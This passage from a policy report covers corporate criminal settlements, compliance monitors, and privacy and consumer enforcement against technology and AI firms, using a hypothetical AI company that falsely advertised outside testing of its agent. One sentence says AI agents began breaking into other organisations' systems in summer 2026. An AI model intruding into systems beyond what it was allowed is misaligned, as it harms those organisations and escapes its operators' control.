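In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm had collapsed. The Cato Institute's *Has the Pendulum Swung Too Far?* objects that Andersen in effect received a death sentence before it finished its appeals. This is a good argument for caution with any irreversible penalty.

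It is less clear how much the conviction contributed to the collapse. Andersen was in serious trouble before prosecutors charged it. The law professor Samuel Buell, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, notes that the SEC already had the firm on a kind of probation after two earlier scandals, and that it faced potentially crippling civil claims over Enron. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* agrees that many problems brought the firm down, but finds a clear causal link between the felony conviction and the loss of its right to audit public companies. Andersen might well have failed anyway, but the conviction made survival impossible because an accounting firm of that kind can't operate without audits.

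In January 2003 the Justice Department told prosecutors to consider the side effects of a conviction when deciding whether to charge a company, and they began to use deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) much more.

### HSBC

In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted to serious failures to stop money laundering. At least $881 million in drug money, some of it from Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, had passed through its American bank. HSBC had rated Mexico low-risk and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from its Mexican affiliate. It had also processed about $660 million in payments that US sanctions prohibited.

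HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement and paid about $1.92 billion. It also accepted a monitor as part of the deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*. Prosecutors charged no individuals. One analyst put the payment at about five weeks of the bank's income.

According to *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, the Justice Department's own money-laundering section recommended prosecuting HSBC. Senior leaders, including Attorney General Eric Holder, overruled it because they feared for the financial system. Holder gave HSBC a take-it-or-leave-it deadline, but the bank apparently won significant changes to the terms after it had passed. The staff worked for Republicans investigating a Democratic administration, and the committee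 never adopted their findings. However, they relied on internal Treasury records, and Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that the size of some banks made it "difficult for us to prosecute them". Two months later, he said that people had misconstrued the remark.

OCCRP's *United States* (2016), a news story from a network of investigative journalists, reports that Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, and British regulators warned that charging HSBC could cause "financial calamity". The Justice Department asked the US Treasury how a criminal case might affect the financial system, but a Treasury official later testified that the Treasury could not offer a meaningful assessment. The leaders who chose not to prosecute seem to have acted on a fear of financial harm that the Treasury could neither confirm nor rule out.

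The fear had some basis. McAdams says a bank convicted of money laundering would lose its charter, the licence it needs to operate. That would have put HSBC's American business in much the same position as Andersen. But a DPA didn't end the bank's legal troubles. In January 2018, HSBC signed another over a scheme to defraud two clients, and paid a $63.1 million penalty plus $38.4 million in restitution and surrendered profits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc Agrees to Pay More Than $100 Million*.

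### Do convictions destroy companies?

*Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (Markoff, 2012) was apparently the first study of what happened to public companies after a conviction. Using Garrett's database, Markoff found that no publicly traded company failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* reports counts from a draft of the study. Of 51 convicted public companies, 36 were still trading on the same exchange without a merger, acquisition or change of name. Another 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff judged that none did so because of its conviction.

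This is strong evidence that conviction doesn't usually destroy a company, but weaker evidence that prosecutors could safely convict the companies they now spare. Prosecutors may have insisted on convictions only where they expected the company to survive, and offered DPAs to the fragile ones. Andersen isn't in the sample because it was a partnership. The sample of 51 is also small. Even if 6% of convictions destroyed the company, a sample that size would contain no such failures about 4% of the time.

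Markoff would keep DPAs for companies whose core business would be threatened by a conviction. That clearly includes Andersen and probably includes HSBC's American bank, but it usually excludes a manufacturer that can keep selling to the public after a guilty plea. Markoff would have prosecutors seek convictions of all other companies, since a plea agreement can require the same internal reforms as a DPA.

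On this evidence, the fear of convictions is justified for companies that need a licence or government contracts to survive, but exaggerated for most others. Even for companies with those needs, the danger comes largely from what regulators do after a conviction, which is sometimes at their discretion.

Werle's ceiling concerns very large *fines*, and Markoff's study can't show whether those are dangerous. The best evidence is the case of the French bank BNP Paribas, which had helped clients evade US sanctions. French officials warned that the fine could restrict credit in France, and that limits on the bank's dollar business could set off a systemic crisis. In 2014 the bank pleaded guilty and paid $8.9 billion, more than four times the ceiling in Werle's example, and its shares rose more than 3% the next morning. The warnings may still have helped reduce the fine, since by one newspaper's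 calculation the Scottish bank RBS had paid over ten times as much for each dollar of allegedly illegal transactions.

Fear of collapse can't explain all of the leniency either. Garrett examined 255 settlements and found that prosecutors almost always set the fine at or below the bottom of the range in the sentencing guidelines, and few of those companies can have been vital to the financial system. McAdams suggests that prosecutors accept low fines because no company will agree to pay more than it expects a judge to impose after a trial.

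## Do settlements and outside monitors change large companies?

Companies seem to break the law about a fifth less often while a monitor is watching them, then return to their old rate once the monitor leaves. The effect of a settlement by itself is harder to judge, because companies that settle differ from those that plead guilty, and prosecutors rarely act when a company breaks the terms.

### From negotiation to release

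Suppose Condor signs a DPA over its false claim that outside experts had tested its AI agent. Its lawyers negotiate the terms with prosecutors in private. Condor admits in writing what it did, pays a penalty and promises reforms. If it breaks the agreement, prosecutors can use the admission in court, so a conviction would be very likely.

*Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) covers 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that publicly listed companies signed between 2001 and 2019. The average agreement lasted 30 months, and the median penalty was $17 million. About 82% of the agreements required a better compliance programme, 51% required changes to the board and 31% required a monitor. Within this group of mostly large companies, size didn't significantly predict who got a monitor, but companies that had reported their own misconduct were less likely to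 get one.

The current rules for choosing a monitor come from Galeotti's *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (2025), which Matthew Galeotti wrote as head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division. For Condor, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Condor proposes three to five candidates and names its favourite. The candidates can't have worked for Condor in the past two years, and Condor promises not to hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards.
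2. Prosecutors interview the candidates, ask for more names if they are dissatisfied, and recommend one to a committee of department officials.
3. The monitor draws up a work plan and a budget. Condor pays, but the agreement caps the monitor's hourly rates and prosecutors approve the cost of each phase in advance.
4. The monitor inspects the company, recommends changes and reports to both Condor and the government. All three meet at least twice a year.
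5. When the term ends, Condor's leaders certify, under penalty of law, that its compliance programme is effective. Prosecutors then drop the charges.

An outside monitor can get broad access to a company. In Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors*, former monitor Dan Ray describes meeting everyone from the chairman of the board to the most junior sales staff, and touring plants on several continents with a team of up to four accountants and lawyers. Ray says the companies cooperated because they knew they could face a criminal trial if the monitor wasn't satisfied.

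Some monitors can only advise, while others can practically give orders. When the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb signed a deferred prosecution agreement over securities fraud in 2005, the monitor could require the company to take any step he thought necessary to comply. He reported to the Justice Department every quarter, and executives saw his reports only after the department had. According to Gallo and colleagues, he also uncovered unrelated antitrust violations, and the chief executive lost his job.

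The public rarely sees what a monitor finds. Veronica Root Martinez, a Duke law professor who studies monitors, lists the usual reasons in Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). Reports may contain trade secrets, employees may stop trusting a monitor who will publish what they say, and the government is supposed to read the reports on the public's behalf. Companies also fear that a published report would help people sue them. *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License* raises the separate problem that a monitor who answers to both the company and the government has divided loyalties.

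Root Martinez opposes publishing the existing reports because monitors might respond by writing less down and briefing the government orally. She would instead have each monitor write a short public report when the monitorship ends, explaining what the company did and why anyone should trust it. Volkswagen's settlement over cheating on diesel emissions tests required public reports, so publication is possible.

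If Condor breaks the agreement, the Justice Department decides whether to call it a breach. It can prosecute, extend the agreement or do nothing. By mid-2019 the department had signed 535 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements with companies, and Public Citizen found only seven cases in which it had penalised a company for breaking a promise to obey the law. It extended the agreement in four of them and prosecuted in three.

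### When do imposed reforms make sense?

Supporters of these settlements argue that they can reform a company without the damage that a conviction might do to its employees and shareholders. Shirley (2023) points out in *Crime and Punishment* that a DPA or NPA also lets prosecutors supervise a company for years, whereas they generally have no further involvement after a guilty plea. Reform can also cost more than the fine. Walmart agreed to pay $137 million in 2019 to settle a foreign-bribery case, but estimated that it had spent over $900 million on internal investigations and better compliance.

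Another argument is that the prospect of a settlement encourages companies to confess. In 48% of the agreements that Gallo and colleagues studied, the company had disclosed its wrongdoing voluntarily, whereas convicted organisations rarely get full credit for doing so. This difference fits the argument, but it would also appear if prosecutors rewarded companies that were going to confess anyway. Critics whom Claypool cites suspect that some companies tolerate lawbreaking and then "discover" it just before they are caught.

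Two New York University law professors, Arlen and Kahan, make the most developed criticism of the reforms themselves in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (2017). They object that prosecutors invent duties for one company after it has committed a crime. Companies don't know these duties beforehand, so the duties do little to deter the first offence. Arlen and Kahan think it is usually better to announce the same duties to every company in advance and fine those that neglect them.

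They make one exception, for companies whose managers personally gain from weak compliance. Suppose a better compliance department would cost Condor $1 million and save it $3 million in expected fines, for a net gain of $2 million. A chief executive who owns 0.1% of the shares would get $2,000 of that gain but lose a $500,000 bonus on the sales the department blocked, and so would do without the department. Because a fine falls mostly on the other shareholders, prosecutors can help by taking compliance out of the chief executive's hands.

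If the chief executive owned half of Condor, their part of the gain would be $1 million, and they would want the department despite losing the bonus. Arlen and Kahan therefore consider imposed reforms unnecessary when a company has a controlling shareholder with the power and incentive to keep managers in line. They are also sceptical of them when managers promptly reported the crime and cooperated, or when the company has since changed hands. Alpha Natural Resources bought Massey Energy after an explosion at one of Massey's coal mines, and prosecutors then imposed detailed safety reforms on Alpha. But they had been investigating Massey, so they probably knew little about whether Alpha's managers needed such supervision.

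Even where reforms are justified, many settlements impose the wrong ones. Arlen and Kahan argue that a promise to adopt a compliance programme that meets the sentencing guidelines is too vague, and that an annual report written by the company adds little. Prosecutors often lack the time and industry knowledge to judge such a report, and those who negotiated the deal may have changed jobs. Arlen and Kahan want settlements to assign precise duties to specific people who can expect to be held accountable for them, or to transfer responsibility to outside directors or a monitor.

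I expect this argument to be weaker for companies that face a low maximum penalty. Arlen and Kahan prefer fines because they assume fines can rise far enough to change behaviour. If prosecutors can't credibly threaten a large enough fine, they may need to impose reforms even at a company whose managers and shareholders want the same thing.

Prosecutors can also charge managers who profit from crime, but in about two-thirds of the settlements Garrett counted, they charged no individuals. We don't know in how many of those cases prosecutors could have proved a particular person guilty.

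### Do companies that settle offend again?

Public Citizen's often-repeated figure that repeat offenders account for 15% of these settlements comes from a 2019 study of the 535 agreements. The study identified 38 companies that signed a DPA or NPA and later faced another federal criminal case. Together, those companies had signed 78 of the 535 agreements.

This is not a reoffending rate, because the 78 agreements include the repeat offenders' first agreements as well as their later ones. HSBC's 2012 and 2018 DPAs both count, for example, although only the first had been followed by another. If each of the remaining 457 agreements was with a different company, the 38 repeat offenders were about 8% of the companies that settled.

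The true rate of reoffending could be higher or lower than 8%:

- The study counts only federal criminal cases, so it misses crimes that nobody discovered and violations that regulators handled in civil cases.
- Companies that settled shortly before the count had little time to reoffend. The department signed 21 of the agreements in the first half of 2019 alone.
- A later case can concern conduct from before the first agreement, in which case the company may not have reoffended at all.

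Of the 38 companies, 36 have appeared on Forbes's list of the world's 2,000 largest public companies, partly because large companies get most of these settlements and have more chances to offend.

Twelve of the study's 38 companies faced a new federal criminal case before their earlier agreement had expired, and another nine did within 18 months after it ended. Public Citizen found that the department didn't treat any of these 21 cases as a breach. Some may not have been breaches, if the conduct predated the agreement. But a company looking at this record would have little reason to fear the clause about future crimes.

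This evidence can't show whether settling works worse than convicting, because it doesn't include a comparison with companies that pleaded guilty. Shirley made that comparison using US public companies that settled federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. After a DPA or NPA, companies were less likely to be prosecuted again or to face an accounting case from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Shirley found no similar improvement after guilty pleas. However, companies with a DPA or NPA were more likely than those that had pleaded guilty to violate federal, state or local regulations afterwards.

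These settlements may prevent serious crimes but not everyday violations. Another possible explanation is that prosecutors, unlike regulators, are reluctant to reopen a case they have presented as a success. Companies also aren't assigned to one group or the other at random. I don't think the study settles whether a DPA reforms a company better than a conviction, but it is evidence against the claim that DPAs achieve nothing.

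### With and without a monitor

The evidence on monitors is better, though most of it comes from the study by Gallo and colleagues, who knew of no earlier test of whether monitors reduce violations. They compared how the number of violations changed after the 59 agreements that required a monitor and after the 134 that didn't, so that a general decline in lawbreaking wouldn't look like an effect of the monitors.

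While a monitor was in place, companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than those without one. After the monitor left, violations rose back to their level before the agreement. The researchers also used software to analyse how executives talked about ethics and compliance on calls with investors, and found the same temporary improvement.

Prosecutors choose which companies get a monitor, so those companies may have differed from the rest to begin with. The researchers tried to account for this by matching companies with similar characteristics and settlement terms, and the result held up. Regulators also don't seem to go easier on a company that already has a monitor, since Environmental Protection Agency inspections didn't decline during monitorships. Other differences between the companies can't easily explain the timing either, because they would have had to disappear just as the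 monitor left.

The absolute effect may be small. Gallo and colleagues put it at 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but they get that figure by applying the percentage reductions to the 46 violations an average company committed over the whole sample period. If those were spread evenly over 20 years, a company would commit about six during a 30-month agreement, and a monitor would prevent one or two of them. Whether that is worth the expense depends on how serious the prevented violations are. A monitor's direct cost came to about 2% of a company's net income, and monitored companies also produced fewer patents, even after the monitor had left.

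Monitors who had done the job before, and those who stayed longer, left more lasting improvements in how executives talked about compliance. That fits Root Martinez's argument in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that many scandals come from a company's culture, but most monitors are lawyers and former prosecutors, even when the failure was in engineering or finance. She proposes mixed teams that include people who understand the industry and how organisations behave. This seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether such teams have longer-lasting effects.

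### Boeing and TD Bank

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled air-safety regulators about changes to the plane's flight-control system. Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day and admitted responsibility. The agreement didn't require an independent monitor.

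The victims' families had no part in the negotiations. When their representative contacted the department in February 2020, officials replied that Boeing wasn't under criminal investigation. They later apologised and blamed a miscommunication, according to the appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

In May 2024 the Department of Justice took the rare step of declaring that Boeing had breached their agreement. Boeing had failed to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the timeline in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In July, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. But in December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, objecting to a diversity provision in how the department would choose the monitor and to the court's minor role in supervising the monitor's work.

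In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors offered Boeing another deal, this time a non-prosecution agreement. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and its own safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but said he had no authority to reject it because prosecutors hadn't acted in bad faith, according to Claims Journal (2025).

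The families appealed and lost in March 2026. They had challenged the original DPA as well as the NPA, but the court held that Boeing's breach had ended the DPA, so there was nothing left to overturn. The ruling took effect in June.

The breach cost Boeing money, although some of the $1.1 billion went into its own factories and staff. But its legal position improved. The criminal charge that was pending before the breach has been dropped, though prosecutors can bring it back if Boeing breaks the NPA. Claypool notes that the Biden administration had announced it would disfavour successive DPAs and NPAs with the same company, and Boeing has now had one of each. It's unclear how much of this outcome reflects Boeing's importance and how much the change of government. The department did at first insist on a guilty plea, so Boeing wasn't immune from prosecution.

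TD Bank's plea, from the same period, went through. In October 2024, the Canadian bank's American arm pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and failing to maintain proper controls against laundering. It agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties, including about $1.8 billion to the Justice Department, and accepted a monitor for three years. A banking regulator also barred its American banks from growing beyond about $434 billion in assets.

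TD Bank's American arm was convicted and stayed open. HSBC had avoided a conviction for similar failures 12 years earlier because officials feared that convicting it would harm the financial system. TD's case is some evidence that prosecutors can convict a very large bank if regulators are prepared to let it keep its licence, though the Canadian parent company wasn't convicted. The limit on TD's growth may matter more than the fine, because the bank can't pay to have it lifted.

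### Justice Department policy since May 2025

Federal policy on monitors changes with the administration. Under Barack Obama, about a third of deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements required one. The first Trump administration told prosecutors in 2018 to use fewer, the Biden administration reversed that in 2021, and the second Trump administration cut back again on May 12, 2025. A company considering a crime can't know which policy will apply if the crime is discovered five years later.

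Galeotti's memo of that date tells prosecutors to weigh the following when deciding whether a company needs a monitor:

- how likely the crime is to recur in a way that significantly affects US interests
- whether a regulator can already supervise the company well enough
- how good the company's compliance programme is when it settles
- whether the company can test and update that programme by itself

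Condor has no equivalent of a banking regulator, which favours appointing a monitor. But it can afford to rebuild its compliance department and hire outside consultants before it settles, and under the memo, prosecutors should consider whether such consultants make a monitor unnecessary. Wren would find it much harder to do this. However, a monitor's cost must now be proportionate to the offence and to the company's profits and size, which should protect Wren from a bill it could not pay.

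A second memo, Galeotti's *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (2025), sets a three-year limit on settlements with companies that cooperate and put things right, except in exceedingly rare cases. The average agreement already lasted only 30 months, so the limit will affect only the minority that run longest. However, Gallo and colleagues found the most lasting improvements where monitors stayed longest.

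Galeotti also ordered reviews of every existing settlement and monitorship. By the date of the memo, the Criminal Division had ended several agreements early because it judged that the companies had met their terms. The memo doesn't name the companies. Ending a monitorship early saves a company money and does no harm if the company has really reformed. But if violations usually return when the monitor leaves, they will return sooner.

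The department-wide policy of March 2026 continues in this direction by imposing no monitor on a company that reports itself and cooperates fully. Galeotti's second memo makes individuals the first priority for prosecution. That would answer some of the criticism if prosecutors followed through, but they charged no individuals in the Alibaba and EagleBank settlements.

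## How have privacy and consumer regulators treated technology companies?

European privacy regulators have imposed far larger fines on big technology companies than on anyone else. Ireland imposed most of these fines but has collected less than 1% of the money. In AI cases, nearly every penalty that still stands fell on a small company. These regulators are the closest precedent for AI safety enforcement because they already police the technology giants and have begun to police AI products.

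### Who gets fined under European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. It covers almost anyone who handles personal data, from a snack stand with a security camera to Meta. National regulators enforce it and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, for the more serious violations.

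Most GDPR fines are small, and a few large ones make up most of the money. *The Changing Tides of Data Protection Regulation and Enforcement in Europe* (Daigle and Khan, 2022) counts more than 900 fines by the end of 2021, worth €1.32 billion. Nearly 450 were below €10,000 and together made up less than 0.5% of the total value, while the 50 largest made up more than 97%. By July 2023, about 60% of fines were €10,000 or less, according to *A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023). CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) lists 2,685 fines worth €6.11 billion by March 2026. Thirteen Irish fines on big technology companies account for about two-thirds of that amount.

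Fan (2022), in *The Hidden Harms of Privacy Penalties*, sorted the defendants in about 580 penalty decisions by type. Major corporations received 172 of the penalties, other medium and large businesses 127, small businesses 90 and private individuals 34. Small firms are the overwhelming majority of European businesses, so a large company is much more likely than a small one to be fined, just as large American companies are more likely to be convicted. In both cases, nobody knows how the rates compare per violation.

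Fan is mainly concerned about what happens to the small targets. At least 23 of the 90 small-business cases were criminal, as were at least 7 of the 34 against individuals. Many began with a grudge. For example, the owner of a Vienna kebab stand and an employee put up cameras to record what they said was harassment by a police inspector. The inspector reported them to the privacy regulator, which fined them €1,800. A court later reduced the fine to €1,500.

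Another Austrian case involved a driver who had cameras on his car and earned €900 a month. The regulator fined him €300, about 2.8% of his yearly income. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, the largest ever under the GDPR, was about 1% of its revenue for the previous year. Income and revenue aren't the same thing, but the comparison shows that a small fine can be a heavier burden than a record one.

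Large and small businesses also tend to break different rules. Fan found that 39% of the penalties on small businesses involved failing to tell people how their data would be used, compared with 10% for major corporations. Poor data security was a factor in 27% of the penalties on major corporations and 11% of those on small businesses.

*Thought the Top 250 GDPR Fines Were High?*, by the law firm Keller and Heckman, is the most direct test of the punishment claim. It compares 307 fines with a scale that European regulators proposed in May 2022. The scale multiplies the legal maximum by a factor that depends on the company's revenue. The starting amount for a fine is then 0–10% of the result for a violation of low seriousness, 10–20% for medium seriousness, and 20–100% for high seriousness.

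Of the 217 fines on companies with revenue above €250 million, 97% fell in the low band, even though regulators often described the violations as severe. Of the 60 fines on companies with revenue under €50 million, 83% fell in or above the high band.

The study is poor evidence that small companies paid a lot for their size, because that result is largely an artefact of how the firm chose its sample. The firm left out most fines under €40,000, and it warns that many of those may have gone to small companies. For a company with €20 million in revenue and a legal maximum of €20 million, the scale's factor is 2%, which gives €400,000, so the low band ends at €40,000. Almost any low fine on this company would have been too small to be included in the sample. The study is still good evidence that large companies paid little for their size, because adding the missing fines could only increase the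 share in the low band.

### Ireland's regulator

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European base in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator for anything it does across borders. Many American technology companies have their European base in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, Google and X on behalf of the whole EU, along with the Chinese-owned TikTok. The Irish regulator imposed nine of the ten largest GDPR fines that have not been overturned, according to CMS.

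The table is calculated from the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list of every fine it had imposed by April 20, 2026.

| | Big technology companies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fines | 13 | 22 |
| Total imposed | €4,035 million | €3.3 million |
| Total collected | €17.5 million | €2.6 million |
| Share of the money collected | 0.4% | 80% |
| Fines under appeal | 11 | 1 |
| Median time from inquiry to decision | About 37 months | About 22 months |

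The times are estimates for the 29 fines whose inquiry numbers seem to include the month the inquiry began. The slowest technology inquiry, into a data breach at Facebook, took more than six years.

Irish law explains most of the gap in collection. A fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection until the court has ruled. WhatsApp was still appealing a €225 million fine from August 2021. A company can also profit from the delay. If Meta earns 4% a year on the €1.2 billion it has yet to pay, it makes €48 million for every year the appeal lasts, unless a court adds interest.

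The "everyone else" group in the table consists mostly of public bodies and includes Bank of Ireland, a big company that paid both of its fines, so the table does not compare large companies with small ones. Meta also paid a fine of €17 million, and Twitter (now X) paid one of €450,000. The size of the fine seems to matter more than the size of the company. A company can justify years of legal fees to fight a €400 million fine, but fighting a €15,000 fine would cost more than paying it. The technology companies may still lose their appeals and have to pay.

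This hasn't slowed the commission. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China and ordered the company to change its practices, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In February 2026 it had five large inquiries into X under way, and others into TikTok, Google and Meta, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

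Other countries have also had trouble making large fines last. In 2021 Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising, then the largest GDPR fine. An appeal court annulled it in March 2026. According to the CNPD (2026), the court confirmed most of the violations but ruled that the regulator had to consider whether Amazon had been negligent, a requirement that the EU's top court had set out only after the fine. Amazon had changed its practices by then. Six other fines that the CNPD imposed in 2025 ranged from €1,277 to €175,000 (CMS, *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg*, 2026). Britain's regulator cut two large fines before they became final. In 2019 it announced plans to fine British Airways £183 million and the hotel chain Marriott £99 million, but the next year it fined them £20 million and £18.4 million.

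None of the nine largest Irish fines had been collected by April 2026, and the Amazon fine, which would have ranked second, no longer exists.

Fines are rare for companies of any size. The campaign group noyb calculates in *Data Protection Day* that only 1.3% of cases before EU privacy regulators end in a fine. It also attributes €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines imposed between 2018 and 2023 to its own litigation. noyb has an interest in reporting a large share, but if the figure is even roughly right, much of the pressure on the technology giants came from one small organisation that knew how to file complaints.

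### Newer laws for online platforms

Two newer EU laws were designed to target the largest companies. The Digital Markets Act applies only to "gatekeepers", a handful of companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission imposed the first penalties under the act in April 2025, fining Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertising. Each fine was a little over 0.1% of the company's 2024 revenue, compared with a maximum of 10%.

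The Digital Services Act covers smaller platforms too, but places its strictest duties on those with more than 45 million users in the EU. The Commission issued its first fine under that law in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million over misleading "verified" badges, poor advertising records and barriers to researchers who wanted data. The Commission did not single out small developers under either this law or the Digital Markets Act, but its first fines under the Digital Markets Act were a very small share of the maximum allowed.

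Britain's Online Safety Act covers sites of every size, but the first companies fined under it were much smaller than the big technology companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information. In November it fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude images, £50,000 for lacking proper age checks. In December it fined AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, £1 million, also for lacking proper age checks.

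4chan has a big audience, but none of the three is a technology giant. This fits the claim that regulators pursue smaller companies better than anything in the GDPR record does. But the pattern can be explained without any preference for small targets, because early fines tend to go to whoever refuses most plainly. Large platforms have staff who answer Ofcom's letters and negotiate changes, while 4chan openly refused to cooperate.

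### Facebook's two orders

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, accused Facebook of promising users privacy and then sharing their information anyway. Facebook settled, and the order became final in August 2012. It carried no fine because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Facebook promised not to mislead users about privacy, to get their consent before sharing data in ways their privacy settings didn't allow, and to submit to an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

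The outside assessments missed Facebook's most important privacy problem. In 2017 PwC, the accounting firm Facebook paid to do them, concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million.

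Because Facebook was already under an order, the FTC could seek a fine. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. It also agreed to set up a privacy committee on its board and to have its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, certify compliance every quarter. The commissioners approved the deal three to two.

The majority pointed out that the penalty was about 20 times the largest previous privacy fine anywhere in the world, and equal to about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. They doubted that a court would have awarded more. The two dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, objected that the deal did not change the business of collecting data to sell advertising, which gave Facebook its reason to break the rules. They also objected that it held no executive personally responsible and protected the company from claims over other possible violations. Facebook's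 shares rose when news of the amount leaked, which suggests that investors had feared something worse. Facebook had already warned them to expect a fine of up to $5 billion, so the rise doesn't mean the fine did the company no harm.

Both sides have a point. Facebook paid the FTC's penalty, which was several times larger as a share of revenue than Meta's record GDPR fine. The FTC also punished a breach of its order, while the Justice Department has rarely punished breaches of deferred prosecution agreements. But the fine came seven years after the order, and in May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply with the new order as well.

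For a frontier lab, the first stage may matter more than the second. An order without a fine makes the next violation much more expensive, even though the order itself looks lenient.

### AI cases before summer 2026

The table lists the main privacy and consumer cases involving AI from before the summer of 2026, when AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems.

| Date | Enforcer | Target | Size | Law | Stage | Penalty |
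|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Italy, Greece, France, UK | Clearview AI | Startup | Privacy | Fined in each country | €20 million in Italy alone |
| June 2024 | Ireland | Meta | Technology giant | Privacy | Resolved through talks | None; paused AI training |
| August 2024 | Ireland | X, over Grok | Large platform | Privacy | Closed September 2024 | None; stopped training on EU posts |
| September 2024 | Texas | Pieces Technologies | Small developer | Consumer | Settled | No money; marketing rules |
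| September 2024 | FTC | DoNotPay | Startup | Consumer | Settled | $193,000 |
| September 2024 | FTC | Rytr | Small developer | Consumer | Settled, then reversed | Ban, since lifted |
| September 2024 | FTC | Three online-shop schemes | Small businesses | Consumer | Closed in 2025 | Bans and loss of assets |
| November 2024 | Italy | OpenAI | Frontier lab | Privacy | Annulled March 2026 | €15 million, now void |
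| January 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek | Chinese AI lab | Privacy | In force in March 2026 | Ban in Italy |
| April 2025 | Italy | Luka, maker of Replika | Startup | Privacy | Under appeal in May 2025 | €5 million |
| January 2026 | UK | X, over Grok | Large platform | Online safety | Investigation opened | – |
| January 2026 | European Commission | X, over Grok | Large platform | Digital Services Act | Investigation opened | – |
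| January 2026 | California | xAI, over Grok | Frontier lab | State law | Investigation opened | – |
| February 2026 | Ireland | X, over Grok | Large platform | Privacy | Inquiry opened | – |

The five FTC cases were part of one campaign, Operation AI Comply. Three targeted businesses that promised customers easy income from online shops supposedly run with AI. One of them, Ascend Ecom, allegedly defrauded people of at least $25 million, according to PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes*. A later update to *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024) reports that the operators of the three businesses were barred from such ventures in 2025 and had to give up assets to repay customers. These three cases involved familiar scams marketed with AI claims, so they are weak evidence of how the FTC would treat an honest small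 developer.

The DoNotPay and Rytr cases are more informative. DoNotPay sold an automated legal service and agreed to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Announces Crackdown on Deceptive AI Claims, Schemes* (2024). Rytr sold a writing assistant whose features included drafting customer reviews. The FTC argued that customers could use it to post large numbers of fake reviews online, and Rytr accepted a ban on offering any review-writing service.

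In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled Rytr's order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* states that the original complaint never alleged that anyone published a false review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew of one. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued in an earlier dissent that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and printers. The FTC was also carrying out President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which it had to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. Rytr, a small developer, was therefore among the first to benefit from a policy that people often describe as favoring the big labs.

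Texas was also lenient with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals. The state alleged that Pieces had overstated the software's accuracy, and in the settlement Pieces paid nothing but accepted stricter rules for its future marketing. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* describes the settlement as the first by a state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software.

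### Replika and ChatGPT

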